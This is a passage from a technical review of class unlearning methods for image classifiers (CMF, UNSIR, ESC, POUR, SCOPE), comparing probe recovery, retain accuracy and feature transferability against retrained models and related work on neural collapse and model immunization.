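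| Random labels with CMF | 85.71 | 81.47 | **59.20** | 66.44 | **32.80** | 36.58 |
| SalUn with CMF | 84.68 | 83.39 | **59.40** | 67.20 | **41.20** | 46.14 |
| NegGrad+ with CMF | **68.02** | 75.29 | **55.20** | **50.62** | **41.20** | 53.82 |
| SCRUB with CMF | **60.68** | **62.77** | **55.60** | **58.34** | **36.80** | 54.28 |
| UNSIR with CMF | **31.16** | **28.65** | **35.20** | **20.98** | **26.80** | **23.02** |

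The CMF versions recover less than the retrained model in 19 of the table's 30 results, although Gao and colleagues write that they do so "consistently". Five of the 19 are again in the column for one CIFAR-100 class, where the original model also recovers less than the retrained one. In the other columns, the count is 14 of 25. UNSIR is the only method that recovers less than retraining in all six columns, and SCRUB does so in five. Random labels and SalUn do so only when a single class is forgotten on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet.

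UNSIR's recovery is also below retraining's in all six columns under the nearest-class-mean rule, so the result does not depend on the probe. For one CIFAR-10 class, recovery is 9.29% after UNSIR and 47.06% after retraining. The difference is least certain for one Tiny-ImageNet class, where the retrained model's recovery has a standard deviation of 17 points over five classes.

CMF lowers probe recovery in 28 of 30 cases compared with the same unlearning method using an ordinary head. But Gao and colleagues also changed the training settings when they added CMF. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate is 20 times higher with CMF than without it for random labels and SalUn, and 50 times higher for SCRUB. The larger steps may have disturbed the features more, regardless of which head was used.

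On CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ and UNSIR use the same learning rate and number of epochs with and without CMF, so they test its effect more fairly. With one forget class, recovery after NegGrad+ hardly changes (67.09% without CMF and 68.02% with it), while recovery after UNSIR falls from 85.29% to 31.16%. Gao and colleagues do not explain why CMF lowers recovery with UNSIR but not with NegGrad+. One difference between the methods is that UNSIR trains on generated noise instead of the forgotten images.

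### What the lower recovery costs

The CMF versions also forget less at the output. When random labels are used to unlearn one CIFAR-10 class, the deployed model still classifies 80.70% of that class's images correctly, so it has barely unlearned anything. UNSIR does much better, as the table below shows (all figures are percentages).

| Forget classes | Output retain: retrained | Output retain: UNSIR | Output retain: UNSIR with CMF | Output forget: UNSIR with CMF | Probe retain: retrained | Probe retain: UNSIR | Probe retain: UNSIR with CMF |
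|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 94.74 | 91.84 | 91.79 | 12.91 | 90.49 | 89.71 | 91.63 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 95.37 | 92.87 | 93.56 | 11.51 | 85.64 | 88.21 | 93.01 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 76.01 | 73.77 | 72.72 | 21.00 | 74.09 | 73.40 | 72.91 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 76.50 | 73.58 | 72.61 | 9.16 | 69.34 | 72.15 | 72.51 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 | 66.52 | 64.66 | 60.81 | 14.00 | 65.90 | 63.88 | 60.96 |
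| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 | 66.38 | 65.46 | 61.34 | 14.44 | 65.21 | 62.87 | 61.27 |

UNSIR with CMF is thus worse than retraining in both senses distinguished earlier. It loses 1.8 to 5.7 points of output-level retain accuracy, and its accuracy on the forgotten class is still 9% to 21%.

The second drawback is avoidable. Whoever deploys the model can delete the forgotten class's output unit after unlearning, which brings output-level forget accuracy to zero without changing the features or lowering retain accuracy. Gao and colleagues did not try this, but it follows from how the head works. That leaves the loss of retain accuracy as the only real drawback at the output.

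Deletion should also reduce the loss in accuracy a little, since it can correct predictions for retained images that the model misclassified as a forgotten class. When Zheng and colleagues suppressed the forgotten classes of an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, retain accuracy rose by 0.6 points for one class and 1.0 for three. A similar gain here would cut the accuracy loss from forgetting three CIFAR-10 classes from 1.8 points to less than one.

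In that setting, SCRUB with CMF matches the retrained model's output-level retain accuracy of 95.37%, so it has no loss to recover. Its probe recovery is lower, at 62.77% against the retrained model's 67.33%. It still predicts the forgotten classes 35.11% of the time, which deletion would fix. The difference in recovery is small for an average over five choices of classes, so this is only a hint that a method can forget more than retraining does without losing accuracy.

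On CIFAR-10, UNSIR loses two to three points of retain accuracy even without CMF, and adding CMF does not increase the loss. CMF adds about one point to the loss on CIFAR-100 and about four on Tiny-ImageNet. The trade-off is also least favourable on Tiny-ImageNet, where UNSIR with CMF loses 5 points of retain accuracy with 20 forget classes, and recovery is only 7 points lower than after retraining. With one CIFAR-10 forget class, it loses 3 points and recovery is 46 points lower.

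There is also no fixed relation between how much accuracy a method loses and how much it forgets, and a method can lose accuracy while forgetting little. With one CIFAR-10 class unlearned, NegGrad+ with CMF and UNSIR with CMF have almost the same output-level retain accuracy (91.87% and 91.79%), but the probe recovers 68.02% after NegGrad+ with CMF and 31.16% after UNSIR with CMF.

UNSIR with CMF has higher feature-level retain accuracy than the retrained model on CIFAR-10, by 1.1 points when one class is forgotten and 7.4 when three are, and also when ten CIFAR-100 classes are forgotten. The probe on the retrained model scores lower largely because it labels some retained images as a forgotten class, so the difference does not mean that UNSIR with CMF has better features for the retained classes.

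After UNSIR with CMF, the probe recognises few forgotten images and probably uses the forgotten label less often, which helps its accuracy on the retained classes. Over all ten classes, its accuracy is about 86%, compared with 89% for the probe on the retrained model. The output-level figures are a better guide for someone who needs only the retained classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on the retained classes falls by four to six points on both measures.

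### Vision transformers

Gao and colleagues repeated part of the study with vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. NegGrad+ with an ordinary head appears to forget more than retraining does, with no loss of accuracy. With 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, the probe recovers 67.50% after NegGrad+ and 81.44% after retraining. Output-level retain accuracy is 85.48% after NegGrad+ and 84.14% after retraining, and feature-level retain accuracy is about equal. But the retrained transformer is a weak reference because it also starts from ImageNet weights, as noted above.

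The CMF head lowers recovery much further and costs more. With ten forget classes on CIFAR-100, the results were as follows.

| Model | Probe, forget | Probe, retain |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 87.82 | 90.13 |
| Random labels with CMF | 41.10 | 86.01 |
| SalUn with CMF | 34.70 | 85.37 |
| NegGrad+ with CMF | 22.30 | 81.19 |

On Tiny-ImageNet with 20 forget classes, NegGrad+ with CMF lowers recovery to 33.98%, but feature-level retain accuracy falls to 69.65%, about 15 points below the retrained model's. The experiments do not include UNSIR or SCRUB, the two methods that did best with CMF on convolutional networks.

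Some of the lowest recovery figures are also too low. With one forget class on CIFAR-100, the probe recovers 23% to 25% of that class's images after each of the three CMF methods, while the deployed CMF head classifies 53% to 56% of them correctly. That head is itself a linear classifier on the same features, so a linear classifier can recognise at least twice as many of the forgotten images as the probe did.

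### No test on a new task

The proposed trade-off concerns transferability, but Gao and colleagues did not test any of their models on a new task. They infer that a model has become less transferable because a probe recognises fewer images of the forgotten class. The probe could do worse because the features have become worse for unfamiliar classes in general, or because the method has scattered the forgotten class's features without affecting the other classes.

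In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) ran the missing kind of test on the standard methods, but not on CMF. They made a small vision transformer forget 20 of the CIFAR-100 classes, one from each group of similar classes, then froze its features and trained a new head to recognise 102 kinds of flower.

| Model | Accuracy on flowers (%) |
|---|---|
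| Retrained | 90.29 |
| Original | 89.71 |
| NegGrad+ | 84.44 |
| SalUn | 80.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.62 |
| Random labels | 75.46 |

All four unlearning methods in this table left the features less transferable than retraining did. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, random labels, SalUn and fine-tuning removed little of the forgotten class, while NegGrad+, which lost the least on flowers, removed more. The two studies used different networks and forget classes, so they are only loosely comparable. Fine-tuning has no step designed to erase anything, yet it lost almost 11 points, which suggests that much of the damage comes from the extra training itself.

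Dolgova and colleagues also identified features that the retrained models had and the SalUn models lacked. Adding these features back to the SalUn models recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a second task, recognising breeds of cats and dogs. Adding random features did not have the same effect.

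## Whether less transferable features cost accuracy

Gao and colleagues assume that a model can become less transferable and that it loses accuracy when it does. A low probe score for the forgotten class can reflect a general loss of transferability, which hurts performance on every new task, or a selective loss confined to that class. Only a test on an unrelated task can distinguish the two. A general loss would ruin the face service described earlier, which has to work on new faces.

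### Training losses that raise accuracy and lower transfer

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, found that a model can lose transferability and gain accuracy at the same time. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each, then froze the features and fitted linear classifiers for eight other image collections. They also measured class separation, defined as

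1 − (average distance between images of the same class) / (average distance between all images),

where distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. Class separation is 1 when every class has shrunk to a single point, as in neural collapse. The table gives accuracy (%) on ImageNet and on four of the eight collections.

| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Food | CIFAR-100 | Cars | Pets |
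|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 73.4 | 75.7 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Dropout before the head | 77.5 | 0.461 | 72.6 | 75.0 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Normalised scores | 77.8 | 0.517 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 45.4 | 92.0 |
| Extra penalty on head weights | 77.7 | 0.572 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
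| Penalty on large scores | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 72.3 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 56.3 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss in the earlier sections, gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the best features for food, CIFAR-100 and cars. Cosine softmax, which scores a class by the angle between the features and that class's row of the head, was 0.9 points more accurate than softmax cross-entropy on ImageNet but 23.6 points less accurate on cars. Squared error was 45 points less accurate on cars, with no significant change on ImageNet. Accuracy fell least on pets, probably because 25 of the 37 breeds in that dataset are also ImageNet classes.

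Cosine softmax has a temperature setting that controls how sharply the model's probabilities respond to the angles. When Kornblith and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.04, ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.6% and accuracy on cars fell from 62.9% to 45.1%. At 0.08, ImageNet accuracy was still 77.6%, but accuracy on cars had fallen to 25.7%. The first increase showed the reverse of the trade-off that Gao and colleagues proposed, since the more transferable model was less accurate on ImageNet. The second increase made the model less transferable without changing its ImageNet accuracy.

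This drop in transferability is general, since it affected most of the new tasks and nobody had chosen a class to forget. The nine loss functions produced similar features in the early and middle layers, and differed only in roughly the last third of the network. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on each new task, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for every loss function. A low probe score on the final features is therefore weak evidence of what someone with the full set of weights could recover.

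These results suggest that retraining with squared error, or with cosine softmax at a high temperature, should make the missing class harder for a probe to find than it is in the usual retrained model. This requires no unlearning method and need not lower retain accuracy. The effect may be smaller for a missing CIFAR class than for cars, because the CIFAR class resembles the retained classes more closely than cars resemble most of ImageNet. If a model has already trained on the class, the same losses would probably hinder forgetting. When Kornblith and colleagues refitted the ImageNet head on 40,000 held-out images, features with greater class separation gave higher accuracy on the classes used to train them.

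### Collapse in one layer and transfer in another

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) later showed, in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, that this trade-off can apply to a layer without applying to the whole network. They trained the encoder, which is most of the network, with an extra loss that works against collapse by pushing each image's features away from those of its nearest neighbour. A small projector with fixed weights then encourages collapse just before the head. They trained on 100 ImageNet classes and averaged transfer results over eight other datasets. The table converts their error rates to accuracy (%).

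| Network | Features | Original classes | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary training | 87.82 | 50.46 |
| VGG17 | Encoder | 84.48 | 58.15 |
| VGG17 | Projector | 87.38 | 33.64 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary training | 84.62 | 50.58 |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 79.86 | 52.28 |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 83.86 | 36.92 |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary training | 68.22 | 47.32 |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 66.06 | 47.37 |
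| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 67.96 | 36.47 |

Within each network, the projector's features are better than the encoder's for the original classes and 11 to 25 points worse for new tasks. The deployed model uses the projector, and its accuracy is less than one point below an ordinary model's. A company could therefore release only the projector's features, which transfer much less well, and lose almost no accuracy, though anyone with the weights could use the encoder instead. The encoder clearly beats ordinary training only for VGG17, and that gain depends on a change to the normalisation layers. With standard batch normalisation, the VGG17 encoder reached only 48.04% on new tasks.

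Collapse does not always reduce transfer, either. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a loss called NONL, which pulls each image towards its class's row of the head and pushes images of other classes away from that row. NONL raised ImageNet accuracy from cross-entropy's 75.4% to 76.5%, and average transfer over eight datasets from 67.0% to 70.7%. It also brought CIFAR networks closer to neural collapse. A different method, which fixes the head in the ideal collapsed arrangement before training, matched cross-entropy's 75.4% on ImageNet but reached only 54.6% on transfer.

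The two groups got different results with nearly the same loss function. NormFace, which is cosine softmax without the bias, transferred slightly better than cross-entropy in Koromilas and colleagues' tests, whereas cosine softmax transferred much worse in Kornblith and colleagues'. Temperature could explain this, since cosine softmax at its lowest temperature transferred about as well as cross-entropy. Cross-entropy features also reached only 25.9% on cars in Koromilas and colleagues' study, compared with 60.3% in Kornblith and colleagues', so the training and the probes may differ too. Either way, the same drop in transferability does not always reduce accuracy by the same amount.

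### Blocking transfer on purpose

Two lines of research try to produce a selective loss deliberately, so that a company can publish a model without making it useful for a particular harmful or unauthorised purpose. Non-transferable learning trains a network to work on one kind of data and fail on another. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, give its basic objective as

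(average loss on the kept data) − λ · (average loss on the blocked data).

This has the same form as NegGrad+ and may have the same weakness. Only three of the ten training methods that Hong and colleagues tabulate have a term for the features. The others act on the outputs, so a network can lower its score on the blocked data by changing the head. NTP, one of the three with a feature term, moves the class means of the blocked data closer together and spreads each class out around its mean, which should make the classes harder for a new probe to separate.

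Hong and colleagues tested five methods against fifteen attacks and found the methods' robustness unsatisfactory. They also describe earlier work in which fine-tuning on less than 10% of the kept data, with no blocked images, undid the block. Fine-tuning can change the feature extractor, so it is a harsher test than a linear probe.

The other approach, model immunization, targets the probe. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker fits a linear probe by gradient descent, and they try to make this slow. They require an immunized model to make the blocked task much harder to fit than it would be on the raw inputs, make the kept task no harder to fit, and keep accuracy on the kept task competitive.

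Their theory covers a linear extractor θ and a squared loss. The speed of gradient descent then depends on the matrix H = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX and X is the matrix of inputs. The condition number κ is H's largest singular value divided by its smallest, and a large κ means slow progress. The training objective is

(loss on the kept task) + R_well(H_kept) + R_ill(H_blocked).

R_well is half the gap between the largest and the average squared singular values, so reducing it brings κ towards 1. R_ill is 2 divided by the gap between the average and the smallest squared singular values, so reducing it raises κ.

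Suppose the blocked images vary equally along two directions and the extractor shrinks the second a hundredfold. Then κ, the ratio of H's largest singular value to its smallest, is 10,000. The standard guarantee is that each step multiplies the squared distance from the best probe by at most 1 − 1/κ. This ensures that the squared distance falls a hundredfold within about 44 steps when κ is 10, and within about 46,000 when κ is 10,000.

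The extractor has not erased anything in this example, because a probe that gives the second feature a weight 100 times larger makes exactly the same predictions as before. More generally, if θ is invertible, the best linear classifier does equally well with and without immunization, on both the kept task and the blocked one. A probe trained only briefly could therefore score lower on an immunized model than on a retrained one, even if a fully fitted probe recovered everything.

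The method also needs the kept and blocked images to vary along different directions. If both sets have the same main directions in the same order, no extractor can make κ large for one and small for the other. The method is therefore probably a poor fit for forgetting one of ten CIFAR classes, since the classes have much in common.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues report that the method still works on ResNets and vision transformers, which their theory does not cover. Later work is less encouraging. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) argues that the condition number alone does not explain how hard harmful fine-tuning is. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) reports that immunization does not reliably hold when someone trains a new probe.

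### Transfer after unlearning on ImageNet

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, measured transfer directly on unlearned models. They made a ResNet-50 forget 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, froze its features, and classified images from other collections, including CUB (200 bird species), by a vote among the five most similar labelled images. They removed 100 random classes in one experiment and the 100 most similar to the birds in CUB in another. The table gives accuracy (%) on the retained ImageNet classes and on CUB, where the original model scored 43.4%.

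| Model | Random classes: retained | Random classes: CUB | Bird-like classes: retained | Bird-like classes: CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 75.6 | 36.9 | 74.3 | 23.9 |
| Pseudo-labels | 76.9 | 43.3 | 75.5 | 37.3 |
| SCAR | 77.4 | 42.8 | 74.6 | 38.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.0 | 39.0 | 74.9 | 34.5 |
| DUCK | 74.5 | 39.0 | 73.6 | 33.6 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 73.3 | 33.9 | 46.2 | 13.7 |
| SCRUB | 65.7 | 42.2 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
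| Random labels | 13.0 | 8.0 | 34.7 | 4.6 |
| SalUn | 19.1 | 8.0 | 25.8 | 3.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 11.3 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

Retraining without the bird-like classes lowered accuracy on CUB by almost 20 points, while the model still classified 74.3% of retained images correctly. With 300 such classes removed, accuracy fell to 14.0% on CUB and was 75.1% on the retained classes. The loss looks selective, although Kim and colleagues report no results on an unrelated task for these deletions. As with the larger CIFAR-100 deletions, recognition of unseen classes seems to depend on which related classes remain in the data.

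After forgetting the 100 bird-like classes, the five methods that scored below retraining on CUB all lost at least 28 points of accuracy on the retained classes. The pseudo-label method, which relabels each forgotten image as the retained class that the original model rates most probable, preserved accuracy on the retained classes but scored 13 points above retraining on CUB. SCAR, fine-tuning and DUCK had similar results. Fine-tuning appears to be an exception with 200 classes removed, scoring 16.3% on CUB against 19.1% for retraining, but the 16.3% may be a misprint, because fine-tuning scored 34.5% with 100 classes removed and 35.8% with 300.

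The worst results are partly due to the experimental set-up. Kim and colleagues ran random labels, SalUn and gradient ascent on the forgotten images alone, whereas Gao and colleagues' versions of random labels and SalUn also trained on retained images. Kim and colleagues also chose the training settings on random deletions and reused them for the bird-like ones, which may be why SCRUB's retain accuracy fell from 65.7% to 4.2%.

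Contrastive unlearning, which trains the features to separate forgotten images from retained ones, comes closest to the proposed trade-off. A model that forgot 100 random classes this way was 2.3 points less accurate than the retrained model on the retained classes, 3.0 points less accurate on CUB, and 1.5 and 1.9 points less accurate on two collections of everyday objects in different visual styles. The small losses on CUB and both collections suggest that the features became less transferable in general. Kim and colleagues did not fit a probe to the forgotten classes, so it is unclear whether the method also erased those classes more fully than retraining did.

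Moving away from the original features did not bring models closer to retrained ones. When random classes were removed, the original model scored 0.85 against the retrained model on the similarity index described earlier, averaged over the three collections. Pseudo-labels scored 0.87 and random labels 0.06. Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn produced features unlike both the original model's and the retrained model's.

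### Features that retraining learns

An unlearned model can also be less accurate than a retrained one because it lacks something that retraining would have taught it. Dolgova and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to prove that this can happen. Each input has a shortcut that always predicts the label, and a pair of numbers whose product predicts the label in the retained data but the opposite label in the forgotten data. If the forgotten data are 10% of the total, their products are nine times as large as those in the retained data, so the two groups' contributions cancel: 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

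A model trained on all the data therefore relies on the shortcut. Once the forgotten data are gone, the product becomes useful, and a retrained model relies on it so heavily that the shortcut is negligible by comparison. With random-label unlearning, the shortcut remains about 4.5 times as strong as the product, measured by variance, however long the unlearning runs. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the same balance between the two features as retraining, but in some settings it takes nearly as long as retraining from scratch.

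Such a model might do worse than a retrained one on a new task that needs the product, and so look less transferable even though unlearning had erased nothing.

In real networks, Dolgova and colleagues measured how much of the retrained models' features was missing from models produced by eight unlearning methods, weighting stronger features more heavily. In general, models that were missing more did worse on the flower task described earlier. Influence unlearning, which barely changed the original features, scored 0.6 points below retraining. AMUN, whose models were missing three times as much as those from influence unlearning, scored 12.3 points below retraining. Representation Unlearning, which modifies the features directly, scored 4.7 points below. NegGrad+ was an exception and did better than expected from how much its models were missing.

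The same relationship held for breeds of cats and dogs. The networks were trained on CIFAR-100, which has several kinds of flower but no cats or dogs, so losses on both tasks suggest general damage. The retrained models did about as well on flowers as the original, so removing 20 classes did not by itself make the features less useful for that task.

Dolgova and colleagues also trained new heads on the retained images and half of the forgotten ones. Models from some unlearning methods then recognised more of the forgotten images than retrained models did, and models from other methods recognised fewer. The gap was generally larger for models whose features differed more from those of the retrained models. For SalUn, restoring missing features and removing ones the retrained models lacked brought the result closer to retraining. Removing the same features but adding random ones instead of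 the missing ones helped less.

### Whether lower accuracy causes lower recovery

A probe does not use the deployed head, so lower accuracy at the output cannot by itself reduce probe recovery. Accuracy and recovery can fall together only if the features change. With methods such as gradient ascent on ImageNet, damage to the features probably lowered both.

ImageNet accuracy and transfer to other datasets can change independently. After unlearning 100 random ImageNet classes with SCRUB, a model scored almost ten points below the retrained model on the retained classes but five points above it on transfer to CUB. Raising the temperature of cosine softmax from 0.04 to 0.08 reduced transfer without changing ImageNet accuracy.

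Cai and colleagues found that accuracy and recovery rise together during retraining. This happens because the same training builds features that serve both. Stopping early should therefore give a model that recognises less of the missing class but is also less accurate. This would be a crude trade-off, since the features would also be worse for most other purposes. A selective method can avoid this general damage, and how much accuracy it loses should depend mainly on how many retained images share the features it removes.

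## Projecting the forgotten classes out of the features

The most direct way to remove selected features and leave the rest alone is a projection. Suppose a unit vector q points in a direction that carries the forgotten class. Replacing every feature vector z with

z − (q·z)q

sets its component along q to zero and changes nothing perpendicular to q. For several perpendicular unit vectors, which form the columns of a matrix Q, the new vector is Pz, where P = I − QQᵀ. No linear classifier on the new features can use the removed directions.

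A developer could get the same predictions by multiplying the head W by the projection P instead of projecting the features z, because W(Pz) equals (WP)z. The unchanged weights still produce z one step before the projection, so projecting the features protects a deleted person only if the service releases Pz and nobody outside can read z.

### ESC

*ESC* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "knowledge deletion" and a projection method for doing it. The method runs the forgotten images through the feature extractor, stacks their feature vectors into a matrix and applies singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the forgotten features' squared length lies along each. ESC removes the top directions from the features and needs no retained images.

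ESC does not subtract an average from the features first, so the top directions also contain what the forgotten images share with all the others. That shared part can be large. In one of Lee and colleagues' networks, the cosine similarity between the features of any two classes was above 0.5. Removing it may do little harm, because a component that all classes share does not help tell them apart.

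A variant called ESC-T removes individual entries of the direction vectors instead of whole directions. It learns a mask with one number per entry by raising the loss on forgotten images that the model still classifies correctly. It then sets each number to 0 or 1.

Lee and colleagues removed a tenth of the classes from each of three datasets. The table gives test accuracy (%).

| Measure | Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 |
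|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, forget | Retrained | 44.40 | about 57.8 | 63.30 |
| | ESC | 8.23 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| | ESC-T | 25.07 | 8.05 | 0.87 |
| Probe, retain | Retrained | 84.38 | 73.10 | 82.79 |
| | ESC | 86.56 | 65.74 | 88.88 |
| | ESC-T | 86.12 | 71.86 | 88.81 |
| Output, retain | Retrained | 86.02 | 78.87 | – |
| | ESC | 85.59 | 74.21 | 90.57 |
| | ESC-T | 86.08 | 76.73 | 90.57 |

Two of the published figures for retrained models look like misprints. The CIFAR-100 recovery is printed as 87.80%, but the harmonic mean beside it implies about 57.8%. The output accuracies for Tiny-ImageNet are the same as those for CIFAR-10, so that cell is empty in the table.

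On all three datasets, the forgotten classes are less recoverable from the features after ESC or ESC-T than after retraining. CIFAR-10 gives the fairest comparison, because the retrained models for the other two datasets started from ImageNet weights. On CIFAR-10, ESC's recovery is 36 points lower than retraining's, and its output-level retain accuracy is only 0.4 points lower. ESC-T's recovery is 19 points lower than retraining's, with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ESC loses 4.7 points of output-level accuracy and ESC-T loses 2.1.

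The probe was not the best possible linear classifier. On the original CIFAR-100 model, it recognised 69.40% of the forgotten test images, while the deployed head, also linear, recognised 78.50% from the same features. A 9.1-point error would be too small to close the gaps to retraining.

Removing too many directions damages the retained classes. In a separate CIFAR-100 test, the harmonic mean of the probe's accuracy on retained classes and its error rate on forgotten images fell from 95.70 when ESC removed 1.7% of the directions to 74.05 when it removed half.

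### POUR

*POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) removes a single direction from the features, the forgotten class's row of the classifier head. Under neural collapse, this row points along that class's mean. Le, Peng and colleagues proved that if the class means have the ideal, evenly spread arrangement, projecting one out leaves the others evenly spread in one dimension fewer, as they would be in an ideal retrained model. The retained means hardly move. With 100 classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/99, so the projection shortens each retained mean by about 0.005%.

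The accuracies of real networks fit this. After the projection, which Le and colleagues call POUR-P, a ResNet-18 had an output-level retain accuracy of 94.97% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.68% for a retrained model, and 77.65% on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.28%. Forget accuracy was 0.00% on both datasets.

They also proved that forgetting is complete in the ideal case, but the proof concerns the deployed head's predictions, and a new probe can still recognise the class. In the three-class triangle, projecting out class 3 moves its images to the origin, class 1 to (0.75, −0.43) and class 2 to (−0.75, 0.43). The three classes now lie on a line, with class 3 in the middle. A probe can separate them if its rows for classes 1 and 2 equal their new positions and its row for class 3 is zero with a bias of 0.4. Its scores for classes 1, 2 and 3 are then 0, 0 and 0.4 on images of class 3, 0.75, −0.75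 and 0.4 on images of class 1, and −0.75, 0.75 and 0.4 on images of class 2. The probe classifies every image correctly, so feature-level forget accuracy is 100%.

Le and colleagues measured how similar the features were to a retrained model's. They left POUR-P out of this comparison because it does not change the feature extractor. A second version, POUR-D, fine-tunes the extractor on the forgotten images until their features match the projected ones. On CIFAR-10, this raised the similarity on forgotten images from 0.26 to 0.31, where 1 means the same geometry, and retain accuracy fell to 92.86%. On CIFAR-100, similarity fell from 0.60 to 0.57 and retain accuracy fell to 73.44%, almost three points below retraining. By this measure, POUR-D brought the features little or no closer to a retrained model's.

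The projection reduced performance more in some tasks than in others. Le and colleagues applied it to a network that outlines objects in the PASCAL VOC photographs. Removing bicycles lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions by 1.4 points for the remaining categories. Removing cats lowered it by 7.4 points and removing dogs by 6.3, perhaps because the network uses many of the same features for other animals.

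### A lower bound on the damage

For two or more forget classes, a theorem in *SCOPE* gives the least damage that any fixed linear map can do. "Fixed" means that the same matrix T multiplies every feature vector, as in ESC, ESC-T and POUR-P. The theorem measures damage by the change in the retained classes' scores,

cost = Σ (average over retained images of (w·z − w·Tz)²),

where the sum runs over the retained rows w of the head. It requires T to make the forget classes indistinguishable from one another by the 1/K criterion described earlier.

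The proof rests on two assumptions:

- The features of each class follow a normal distribution, and all classes have the same covariance, so classes differ only in their means.
- The retained features have an isotropic second moment, meaning that the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix. The average squared component is then 1 in every direction.

Let U be the space spanned by the differences between the forget-class means. By the theorem, the cost is at least the sum of the squared lengths of the retained rows' components in U.

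T must map every vector u in U to zero, since otherwise two of the means would still differ and a probe could beat chance. The change in a retained score is w·(I − T)z. With an isotropic second moment, the average square of this change is the squared length of (I − T)ᵀw. Because Tu = 0 for every u in U, this vector has the same component in U as w does, so it is at least as long as that component. Projecting out only U achieves this minimum length.

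Suppose two forget classes differ only along the direction (1, 0), and the retained rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Any map that merges the forget classes must discard the first coordinate. For an image with features (x, y), this projection changes the retained scores from 0.6x + 0.8y and −0.6x + 0.8y to 0.8y for both. Each score changes by 0.6x in size, which has an average square of 0.36, so the minimum mean squared change, summed over both scores, is 0.72. If both rows were perpendicular to (1, 0), the minimum would be 0.

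The cost does not measure lost accuracy. In this example the head distinguished the two retained classes only by x, so after the projection their scores tie on every image, and no new probe can separate the classes by those scores either. If the second row is instead (0.6, −0.8), the minimum cost is still 0.72, but both scores lose the same amount, 0.6x, so the head's choice between the two classes never changes.

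With only one forget class, there are no differences between forget-class means, so U contains only the zero vector and the bound is 0. Hiding that class among the retained ones may still do damage, but this theorem does not quantify it.

The theorem also does not prove the trade-off that Gao and colleagues proposed, because it bounds the accuracy lost when a probe can tell the forget classes apart only at chance, a much stricter requirement than beating retraining. A probe over all classes that labels a forgotten image correctly has also picked the right one of the K forget classes, so a map that meets the requirement has a probe recovery of at most 1/K, or 5% for 20 classes. In the retrained models that *SCOPE* covers, a probe picked the right one of 20 forget classes 68% to 98% of the time. A method could therefore beat retraining while leaving the probe far above chance, and lose less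 accuracy than the bound.

In an ideally collapsed network, the bound is zero for any number of forget classes, because every retained row makes the same angle with every forget-class mean and is therefore perpendicular to the difference between any two of them. A positive bound means that some retained classes resemble one forget class more than another. For example, a retained wolf class might resemble a forgotten dog class more than a forgotten ship class.

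### How well the bound predicts real damage

*SCOPE* tests a ResNet-18 and a Swin-T, a type of vision transformer, on each of five datasets: CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet, two sets of faces from VGGFace2 (100 and 200 people), and VCTK, a collection of recorded speakers. In all ten combinations of network and dataset, the directions that separate the forget classes lay almost entirely within the space spanned by the retained rows, so these networks are far from the ideal case.

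Across these networks and different numbers of forget classes, the theorem's formula predicted the measured change in retained scores with an R² of 0.93 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit. Part of this agreement is guaranteed, because the formula is exact for any projection if the second moment is isotropic, so the test is mainly of that assumption. The real features were far from isotropic, but the formula still worked. Random projections of the same size, which did not merge the forget classes, changed the retained scores much less, so the damage comes from which directions are removed, not how many.

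The link between predicted damage and lost accuracy matters more to users, and its rank correlation was 0.92 where the forget and retained directions overlapped most. The loss of accuracy also grows with the number of forget classes. On VCTK with Swin-T, ESC's harmonic-mean score under a probe fell from 95.1 with two forgotten speakers to 82.1 with twenty.

### Projecting only the images that look forgotten

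The bound covers only maps that treat every input alike. SCOPE, the method that gives its paper its name, avoids it by projecting mainly those inputs that the original head assigns to a forget class. It replaces z with

z − g(z)·QQᵀz,

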